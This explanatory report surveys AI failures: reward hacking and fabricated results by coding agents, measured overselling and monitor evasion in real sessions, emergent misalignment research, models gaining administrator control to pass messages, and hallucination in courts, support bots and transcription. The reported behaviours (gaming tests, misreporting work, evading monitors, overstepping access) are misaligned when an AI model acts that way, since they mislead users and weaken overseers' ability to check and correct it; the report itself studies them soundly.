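METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covers its work in February and March. According to Rogero, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode, using elaborate methods to obtain the grading material. In March, when the model was already on sale, Anthropic reported a different form of reward hacking, in which Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and searched online for the answers. It succeeded twice and failed sixteen times. Anthropic had disclosed special-casing a year earlier, but a search for hard-coded test values would not have found either of these behaviors.

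METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The cheating disrupted METR's measurement of the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model can complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

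OpenAI had the legal right to block parts of METR's account, though METR says the company's review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI's own *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, also acknowledges that Sol had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. In one case, Sol edited a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. In simulated coding work based on employees' sessions, Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, though OpenAI wrote that the absolute rates were low.

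OpenAI advised users to supervise Sol, particularly on long coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* objects that the selling point of a capable agent is that users don't have to supervise it. The disclosure also has limited practical value, because a user who reads the system card learns that the agent sometimes fabricates results but still can't tell which ones to distrust.

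OpenAI missed a more serious form of reward hacking for over two months. According to Rogero, its models exploited an internal software management system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI learned of this only when it caused a crash in early July. The company patched the weaknesses and continued training. Days later, the models found a new way to communicate, then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests. The two months are not a discovery gap in the usual sense, because the behavior began inside OpenAI, but the company was already studying this flaw and still failed to notice it on its own computers.

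### How often agents oversell real work

Benchmark results are weak evidence of how often agents mislead people in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026 by the research organization Transluce, examines 8,600 real sessions. Some come from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own work.

Transluce measured two behaviors, overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when its messages would lead a reasonable user to think its work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supports. This counts as overselling even if the agent didn't intend to mislead the user or corrected the claim later. An agent evades monitoring when it weakens a check on its own work without permission, for example by skipping a required review.

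A case of either behavior counted as severe if it was flagrant, such as an agent seeing a test fail and then reporting success, or if it had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into a live product.

| Sessions | Overselling | Severe overselling | Monitor evasion | Severe monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 34.7% | 1.8% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

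The rates depend on who is using the agent and for what. Overselling was six times as common in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions. Agents can evade monitoring only where there is a check, so projects with many rules give them more chances to break one. One SWE-chat user, whose sessions had detailed review rules, accounts for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases.

The language model Claude Opus 5 classified the sessions. Transluce refined the model's instructions by checking samples by hand, and had GPT-5.6 Sol challenge every case that Claude labeled severe. Transluce also compared Claude's labels with a small set of human-labeled transcripts, but did not publish how often they agreed. The overall rates are less certain than the rates of severe cases, because Transluce focused on avoiding false alarms among the latter. Its broad definition of overselling also includes some borderline cases.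 In one, an agent listed a new menu link as verified, but the page was behind a login, so the agent could not have seen the link.

Severity ratings also depend on which model is the judge. Apollo Research (2026) had 16 models rate failures it had planted in coding sessions, and some were consistently harsher than others. Claude's Sonnet and Opus models gave lower scores. If Opus 5 has the same tendency, Transluce's rates of severe cases may be too low.

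### Why a known flaw still escapes notice

When an agent reward hacks, the user sees passing tests and a confident summary, just as after real success, rather than the error that an open failure would produce. The leap-year function, for example, could run for decades before anyone entered the year 2100 and exposed the flaw.

Users could find many hacks by reading the code and the record of what the agent did, but that is much of the work they delegated. In one session that Transluce describes, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a project, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. The user became suspicious because they had not been asked any questions. They would have had no such clue if the agent had falsely reported that the tests had passed.

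Omissions are even harder to find, because proving that an agent never ran a required check requires reading the whole transcript. Transluce decided not to measure laziness partly for this reason.

Someone who uses a model only for small, routine changes may see little misbehavior and conclude that the warnings are exaggerated, even if the same model misbehaves more on harder tasks. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) draws on frequent use of agents for difficult work that is hard to check, and suggests that such work makes misbehavior both more common and more visible.

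Even a company that checks some of its agents' work may take a while to notice a pattern. Suppose its engineers run 50 sessions a day and 1.8% of those sessions contain severe overselling, or almost one case a day. If someone carefully reads one transcript in 20, they will find a case about every three weeks and could easily dismiss each one as an isolated mistake.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

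In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking can spread beyond code. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating.

As expected, the model learned to cheat. Rogero reports that it also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, though the researchers had not trained it to do those things. This may be because the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad behavior.

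The experiment shows that the spread is possible, but not how often it happens in models trained for release. The researchers deliberately supplied the knowledge and chose tasks that rewarded cheating. A developer that closes such loopholes early, or whose model rarely finds them, may see much less of this spread.

Further training on human feedback stopped the misconduct in casual chats but not in more complex tasks. A company that tested the model only in such chats would have wrongly concluded that the problem was gone.

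Inoculation prompting worked better. The researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, so a model that cheated was following instructions. The model still learned to hack, but the habit spread much less to its other behavior. Researchers don't fully understand why this works. Anthropic recommended it only alongside other protections, and experiments published in 2026 found gaps in it.

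Punishing every hack that a monitor detects can reward hacks that the monitor misses. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning could lead it to hide its intentions and keep cheating. METR suggests instead using monitors to find loopholes in training tasks and then fixing the tasks.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models do more reward hacking. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, except that newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rogero reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also found more reward hacking in more capable models, except in the GPT family. Cursor judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on one benchmark came from retrieving a known answer. But on SpecBench, a 2026 benchmark, more capable models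 did less reward hacking.

OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT conversations, even though Sol took more seriously objectionable actions in coding. Transluce found overselling in 34.5% of sessions with Opus 4.6 and 17.4% of sessions with Opus 4.7. However, only 46 sessions used Opus 4.7, and people may have given it different work.

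Differences in task difficulty could explain some of the disagreement. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that had behaved honestly on standard tasks could start hacking on harder versions. A new model might therefore look better on an old test and still cheat on the more ambitious work people give it. But Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easier tasks than of harder ones. They suggest that a model may need to understand a task fairly well before it can find a shortcut.

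Reward hacking has increased more clearly in sophistication than in frequency. The early racing program found its loophole by accident, while recent agents have explicitly reasoned about how to fool a grader. This also makes a falling rate of observed cheating harder to interpret, because the model may have become more honest or better at hiding. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly and that OpenAI noticed. It wrote that it might worry more if future models showed much less misconduct, and that an ordinary test before release could not show whether they had learned to avoid detection.

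## Hallucination: a flaw known from the start and rediscovered by each new group of users

Developers knew that language models hallucinate before they offered chatbots to the public. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it warned that the model sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers. By the measure used for the other flaws, the discovery gap was therefore zero. But many people who relied on these models recognized the flaw much later, often after it had caused them trouble, and problems in one profession did little to prevent similar ones in others.

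### Why pretraining produces false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace such answers first to pretraining and then to the way developers grade their models.

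In pretraining, a model learns which statements are likely. It can usually spell a word it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from other people's birthdays, even if it has seen a million of them.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Half the statements in this imagined test are valid and half are random errors. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The researchers prove that

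error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is how often the model writes something false. V is the largest number of valid responses to any question, E is the smallest number of wrong ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.5%. A model that misclassifies 10% of statements about birthdays must give false answers at least 19.5% of the time, minus δ.

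For facts without a pattern, the researchers estimate the error rate using an idea from Alan Turing. The share of observations that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model that has just finished pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. It will rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many texts mention it.

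Some hallucinations have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. A related model that spelled the word out in its reasoning got it right. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be much less useful than a chatbot. Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance more often.

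### Why grading encourages guessing

Most tests of language models discourage models from admitting that they don't know an answer. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing a hallucination.

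Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and each knows the answers to 60. On the other 40, one model replies "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 10 right and 30 wrong.

| Points for a wrong answer | Careful model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| −1 | 60 | 40 |
| −3 | 60 | −20 |

Under ordinary grading, the guessing model scores higher even though it gave 30 false answers, so a developer who chose between the two by score would release the wrong one.

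Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. Answering then raises the model's expected score only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. For example, a threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 points. A model that is 80% sure of its answer can expect to gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by giving it, while one that is 60% sure can expect to lose 0.6 points.

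The researchers want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring. They think adding a few separate hallucination tests won't help much while most other benchmarks still reward guessing. Their account of the pressure on developers is plausible, but it doesn't show how much hallucination that pressure causes. A company willing to accept lower scores on public benchmarks can still penalize confident errors in its own training.

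### Three settings

The dates of first use below are approximate, because nobody recorded when each profession first tried the technology.

| Setting | Early use | Documented failure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Early 2023 | March 2023: a New York law firm cites invented cases | By June 2023: a Texas judge requires certificates about AI use |
| Customer service | After ChatGPT's release in late 2022 | April 2025: a support bot invents a login policy | April 2025: the company labels AI replies |
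| Medical transcription | Between 2022 and 2024 | 2024: a study measures invented passages in transcripts | 2025 and 2026: researchers publish ways to suppress them |

### Invented cases in court

Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, was working on a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". On 1 March 2023 the firm filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they couldn't find the cases. According to Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, the firm admitted what had happened only on 25 May, 85 days after the filing and nearly six months after OpenAI's warning at ChatGPT's launch.

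The court's opinion shows that the lawyer, Schwartz, looked for the full text of one case, *Varghese*, and could not find it. This contradicts the argument in *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) that his review gave no signal that could distinguish the real citations from the fake ones. Schwartz told the court he had assumed ChatGPT was finding its cases somewhere, perhaps in unpublished decisions. When he later asked the chatbot whether *Varghese* was real, it said yes.

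The fake decisions had docket numbers and the names of real judges, but one confused the District of Columbia with Washington state and cited itself as precedent. Judge Castel rejected Schwartz's claim that he hadn't suspected the cases were fake until May. Castel found bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty, partly because the lawyers had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

Some judges reacted quickly. Before the sanctions hearing on 8 June, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, had already ordered lawyers to file certificates about their use of generative AI, according to Hinshaw's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT*.

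The best record of later cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. It mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions. The database therefore misses inventions that nobody caught or that no court discussed in a decision.

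A database of hallucinations in legal filings held 129 cases around May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,455 a year later. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks (2026), *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

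Specialized legal software has not eliminated hallucination. Many legal research tools use retrieval, finding relevant documents and giving them to the model before it answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Retrieval helps only if the software finds the right document and the model describes it correctly.

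### Invented policies in customer service

The Air Canada chatbot case almost certainly didn't involve a language model, though many accounts of AI hallucination in customer service begin with it. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling. Another page on the same website said he could not apply after traveling.

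Air Canada admitted on 8 February 2023 that its chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline and the passenger could not agree on a refund. A year later, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. According to the ruling (Rivers, 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*), the airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it appears on an ordinary page or in a chat.

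Moffatt's conversation took place 19 days before ChatGPT's release. The tribunal heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked, but an Air Canada spokesperson said the company had developed it before generative AI was available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. The ruling is useful for showing who pays when a chatbot misleads a customer, but it left open whether the developer of a language model would owe anything to the customers of a company that built on the model.

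*A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes a clearer example of hallucination at Anysphere, the maker of the AI coding tool Cursor. In April 2025, users were logged out when they switched devices. When they asked why, a support bot called "Sam" told them this was expected under a new login policy, but no such policy existed.

The story spread among programmers, and some reported canceling their subscriptions. Within days, one of Anysphere's founders apologized. The company also began labeling support replies written by AI, according to a Register report quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. Anysphere builds its product on language models, so its staff almost certainly knew that the models hallucinate. Its customers thought they were writing to a person, so they had no reason to suspect a hallucination.

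Anysphere also discovered this hallucination unusually quickly, because the bot gave a false explanation to people who were already annoyed and who shared their experiences online. But a customer who gets a plausible wrong answer about a refund may just give up.

### Invented speech in medical transcripts

Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in September 2022, has a component that works much like a language model. After another part of Whisper converts the sound into numbers, this component writes the transcript piece by piece, predicting each piece from the sound and from what it has already written. When the sound contains little information, it can still continue with a likely sentence. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) identifies this step-by-step writing as amplifying the model's hallucinations.

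OpenAI's documentation for Whisper warned that its transcripts could include text nobody had spoken, and advised against using the model where errors could have serious consequences. Clinics still began using transcription tools built on it. Koenecke and colleagues measured the problem only in 2024, in their study *Careless Whisper*.

Researchers ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings used to study the language disorder aphasia, through Whisper. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that about 1% of the transcripts, or roughly 130, contained entire phrases or sentences that weren't in the audio, and that 38% of those inventions, or about 50, were harmful, for example because they described violence or made up associations. Hallucinations were more common in recordings with long pauses, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper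 via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). This is a particular concern in medicine, where a patient may speak haltingly because of the illness being treated.

The 1% rate is per clip, not per medical visit. If a visit were as long as 50 clips, and each clip had an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, the chance of at least one invention in the visit would be 39%. Real visits may be easier or harder to transcribe than the study's recordings, so this only illustrates how a small rate adds up.

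*Calm-Whisper* argues that reviewers can recognize and remove most hallucinations that occur during speech. A doctor who reads the transcript right after the visit probably can, but a colleague who reads it a month later would need the recording to tell an invented sentence from a real one.

Some newer studies test Whisper on audio with no speech, so any text it produces is a hallucination. In one such test, Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of inputs. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.9% on a different set of recordings. The rates differ so much because they depend on which noises the researchers chose. Neither is an estimate of how often a medical transcript contains an invented sentence.

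Aparin and colleagues cut the hallucination rate in their tests to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity, but this made transcripts of real speech slightly less accurate. A clinic benefits only if its software supplier adopts such a fix. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* points out that Whisper is still widely used and that developers have trained other speech models on its transcripts, which could pass the flaw on. But one of those models, Distil-Whisper, hallucinates less than the original on long recordings, according to *Calm-Whisper*.

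### Hallucination rates in 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini hallucinated 33% and 48% of the time on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for the older o1. The figures attracted attention because the newer models did worse. OpenAI has released several generations of models since then, so these rates are out of date.

Williams and colleagues' audit, which also studied calculator hacking, found that GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, stated invented facts in about 0.3% of its ChatGPT replies. This rate isn't directly comparable to o3's rate on PersonQA, because PersonQA consists entirely of factual questions about people, whereas many ChatGPT users want an email rewritten or a program fixed.

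The true rate of false statements is probably higher than 0.3%, because the reviewing model was likely to miss a falsehood that appeared in both GPT-5.4's reasoning and its reply.

Tests of AI search products measure whether the cited pages support the answer. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) describes an audit of 1,826 citations from the search engine Perplexity, all attached to claims about technology companies. In 34.7% of cases, the page would not open or contained none of the figures cited. A user who clicked on one of those citations could not have confirmed the claim, though some of the answers may still have been correct, and the broken links were not necessarily invented.

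*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several recent speech models on noise that should have produced no text. The models produced text for 25% to 35% of the files, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own system. The researchers chose the recordings themselves, so their system's advantage may be smaller on others.

Current AI therefore has no single hallucination rate. A hospital or law firm would learn more by checking a few hundred AI outputs from its own work than by comparing published rates.

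### Are warnings enough?

The programmer Simon Willison wrote in 2023 that publicity about the Avianca case would probably "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake. That was a reasonable hope, but by May 2025 he considered it naive (Willison, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*).

Some lawyers have repeated the mistake after a personal warning. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite invented cases again and then cited one in the next sentence, according to Scientific American. In another case, a judge wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse" and fined a lawyer $1,000, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

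The Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* is even harder to blame on ignorance, because the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. In January 2026 he admitted using AI to revise a brief without verifying its citations, which included invented quotations attributed to real decisions. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that his corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the decisions.

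A general warning has the same weakness as OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-5.6 Sol, because people still have to check everything, and they learn from experience not to bother. Suppose 1% of a tool's citations are invented. A lawyer who checks 50 of them has a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong and may reasonably start to trust the tool. If the lawyer then files 20 briefs with ten unchecked citations each, about two of the briefs will contain an invented case.

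People may also not realize that a warning applies to them. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior British prosecutor had cited an imaginary case in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Someone using a search engine may not think of it as using a chatbot.

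Scientists have had the same trouble. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented ones. This was two years after the Avianca case, and most scientists must have heard of hallucination by then. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of the invented references. Consultants have also published hallucinations, according to *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026).

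Warnings were not enough to prevent these cases, but they may have prevented others. Nobody counts the invented citations that a lawyer caught before filing because of a story about the Avianca case.

### More cases or a higher rate?

More failures do not necessarily mean a higher failure rate. If people file 10,000 documents written with AI in one year and 1% contain an invented case, courts receive 100 bad filings. If they file 100,000 the next year and 0.5% contain one, courts receive 500. Journalists will report a fivefold increase, although the rate has halved.

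AI use has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. That is an increase of a fifth, while Charlotin's database grew elevenfold between May 2025 and May 2026. But the survey doesn't measure how much each person used AI, and it leaves out people representing themselves, who account for most of the cases. Charlotin also became better known and received more referrals, so part of the database's growth may reflect better detection.

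Few court cases are known to involve AI hallucinations. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* puts the documented rate at one per 41,000 US court cases since the start of 2023. The total includes many cases in which nobody used AI, and the rate leaves out hallucinations that nobody caught, so the risk in a brief written with AI could be far higher.

The decline in 2026 is better evidence about the rate. Robert reports that Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. If people used AI at least as much as before and courts caught the same share of errors, the rate must have fallen. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools and does not consider hallucinated filings a major problem.

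The most recent figures will probably rise, because he adds some cases well after courts decide them. The database held 1,455 cases in mid-May, for example, but the later quarterly figures imply that courts had already decided about 1,600 of the cases it now contains. The decline also isn't visible in Britain. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases by 3 September, and the total in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) was 100 by 28 October.

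The errors may also be getting harder to count. According to Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, a US appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Software can find a nonexistent case in seconds by looking it up, and the nonprofit Free Law Project offers free tools for checking AI's work against court records. But somebody usually has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument.

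## What testing before release can find: rare failures and replayed conversations

Developers knew about hallucination before they released their chatbots, but users encountered most of the other flaws first. Testing before release can miss a flaw because the test is too small to catch a rare failure, or because its prompts don't resemble what users will send. Better statistics can help with rare failures. To make its tests more realistic, OpenAI has begun replaying real conversations through unreleased models.

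### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of its replies. The chance that one reply is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent replies are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean test, the question is how high *p* could be before such a result would take implausible luck. By convention, statisticians draw the line at a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

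*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This "rule of three" gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The table applies it to a model that writes a billion replies a day. That is a round number, but *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) refers to models that receive billions of queries a day.

| Clean replies in the test | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at a billion replies |
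|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | 1 |

Even if a test checks one reply in each of a million conversations and finds no failures, the model could still fail up to 3,000 times a day after release. The true number may be zero, but the test can't confirm that.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

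The rule assumes that the tests are independent, so 1,000 rewordings of the same ten questions don't count as 1,000 tests. It also assumes that test prompts resemble real ones and that the reviewer recognizes every failure. If the reviewer catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

Testing before release can miss even common flaws. GPT-5.1 pretended to search the web, a behavior called calculator hacking, in at least about one in 310 replies. A random sample of 1,000 real replies would have had a 96% chance of including a case. To catch it, OpenAI needed a test that resembled ordinary use and a reviewer able to spot the behavior, rather than a bigger test.

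### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A model may answer a test question safely 999 times and dangerously once, so a single answer tells a developer little about how likely the model is to fail. Asking the question many times gives a better estimate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of a bad answer the question's elicitation probability, which is 0.1% in this example.

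The riskiest questions often account for most of the danger. Suppose users ask 100,000 questions. Ten of them each have a 5% chance of getting a bad answer, and each of the rest has a one in 10 million chance. On average, the ten risky questions will cause 0.5 failures and the other 99,990 together will cause 0.01. A developer estimating whether anything will go wrong can almost ignore the ordinary questions.

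Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one failure across many questions can be high even when the chance for each question is low. For example, if each of a million questions has a one in 100,000 chance of getting a bad answer, about ten will get one. For questions with failure probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

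The more questions a set contains, the riskier its worst question usually is, and Jones and colleagues found that this risk increases in a regular pattern. The table below illustrates the pattern with invented figures. The developer has measured the first two rows and wants to forecast the others.

| Number of questions | Probability *p* for the riskiest | −log₁₀ *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 4 |
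| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.56% (forecast) | 2.25 |
| 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) | 1.69 |

Each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the figure in the last column shrinks by a quarter. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant step, so plotting the score −log(−log *p*) against log *n* gives a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to the number of questions they expect once the model is in use.

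The straight line has some basis in extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, those values approach one of three patterns as the sample grows. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, produces this line. The researchers have reasons to expect the Gumbel pattern but cannot be sure that every behavior follows it.

They tested the method mainly on attempts to extract information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances from Claude models. They generated 100,000 questions for each substance so they could make a forecast from a small portion and check it against a much larger one. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

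With a margin of a factor of ten, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Across a broader range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Still, the method was too optimistic only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the questions.

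The forecasts depend on only ten scores, so an unlucky choice of test questions can distort them. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which researchers can read directly from the model's calculations, but real answers can reveal the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment that allowed for this, the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest question would elicit the information in more than half of attempts. However, the researchers had to sample at least 100 answers to each question, which takes a lot of computation.

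The researchers also did not test the method on anything close to a billion questions. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. The questions in both came from the same source, but real users find new uses for a model, and people trying to misuse it change tactics when an approach fails.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a single question using fewer answers. The researchers use importance sampling: they alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. Suppose the altered model gives certain harmful answers 1,000 times as often as the real one. If 50 out of 1,000 answers from the altered model are harmful in this way, the real model's rate is 5% divided by 1,000, or one in 20,000. Measuring that rate directly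 would take many times 20,000 answers.

Both methods require the developer to define the bad behavior first. They could have helped OpenAI estimate how often GPT-5.1 would pretend to search, but only after somebody had thought to check for it.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation doesn't require the developer to guess what users will ask. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

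1. Pick random points in recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything up to the user's message at that point and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Measure how often each known kind occurs and use that rate as the forecast.
5. After the release, measure the real rates in the same way and compare them with the forecasts.

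Suppose a user spent six messages planning a trip with GPT-5.2 and then asked which museums were open on Mondays. GPT-5.4 would receive the conversation up to and including the museum question, and write its own answer. Another model would then judge that answer, and would count an invented fact if the answer stated opening hours that GPT-5.4's private reasoning showed were a guess.

The researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, after automatically removing identifying information. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven covered harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine mostly covered dishonesty, such as lying about tools. No category covered sycophancy in general, but two covered its more dangerous effects, emotional reliance and encouraging delusions.

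The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, because OpenAI had already released both models. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were a fairer test, because nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the day after the final forecasts were registered. The team had registered its first forecasts before the release, but it then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April 2026. The model was already in use by then, so the new forecasts came too late to inform its release.

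### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation succeeded most clearly at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's older "Challenging Prompts" tests, which are built from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Across the nine categories of harmful content that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those changes (92%), while the older tests predicted 7 (54%).

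Nine of the 13 changes came from the retrospective forecasts and only four from GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four of the GPT-5.4 changes right, and the older tests got two. Three of the older tests' six mistakes concerned extremist content, on which every model had scored a perfect zero, so the tests could not show a change. Without that category, the simulation still did better, getting nine of the ten remaining changes right, while the older tests got seven.

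OpenAI reports that the median error in its forecast rates was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rare problem from a common one.

But the simulation was no better overall at forecasting GPT-5.4's rates than assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, though its average score was slightly worse. It did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where it changed less.

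The result for large changes is less impressive than it sounds, because a prediction of no change is always off by the full size of the change. A developer also can't know in advance which rates will change that much. Still, the simulation sometimes warned of a new problem, which assuming no change can never do.

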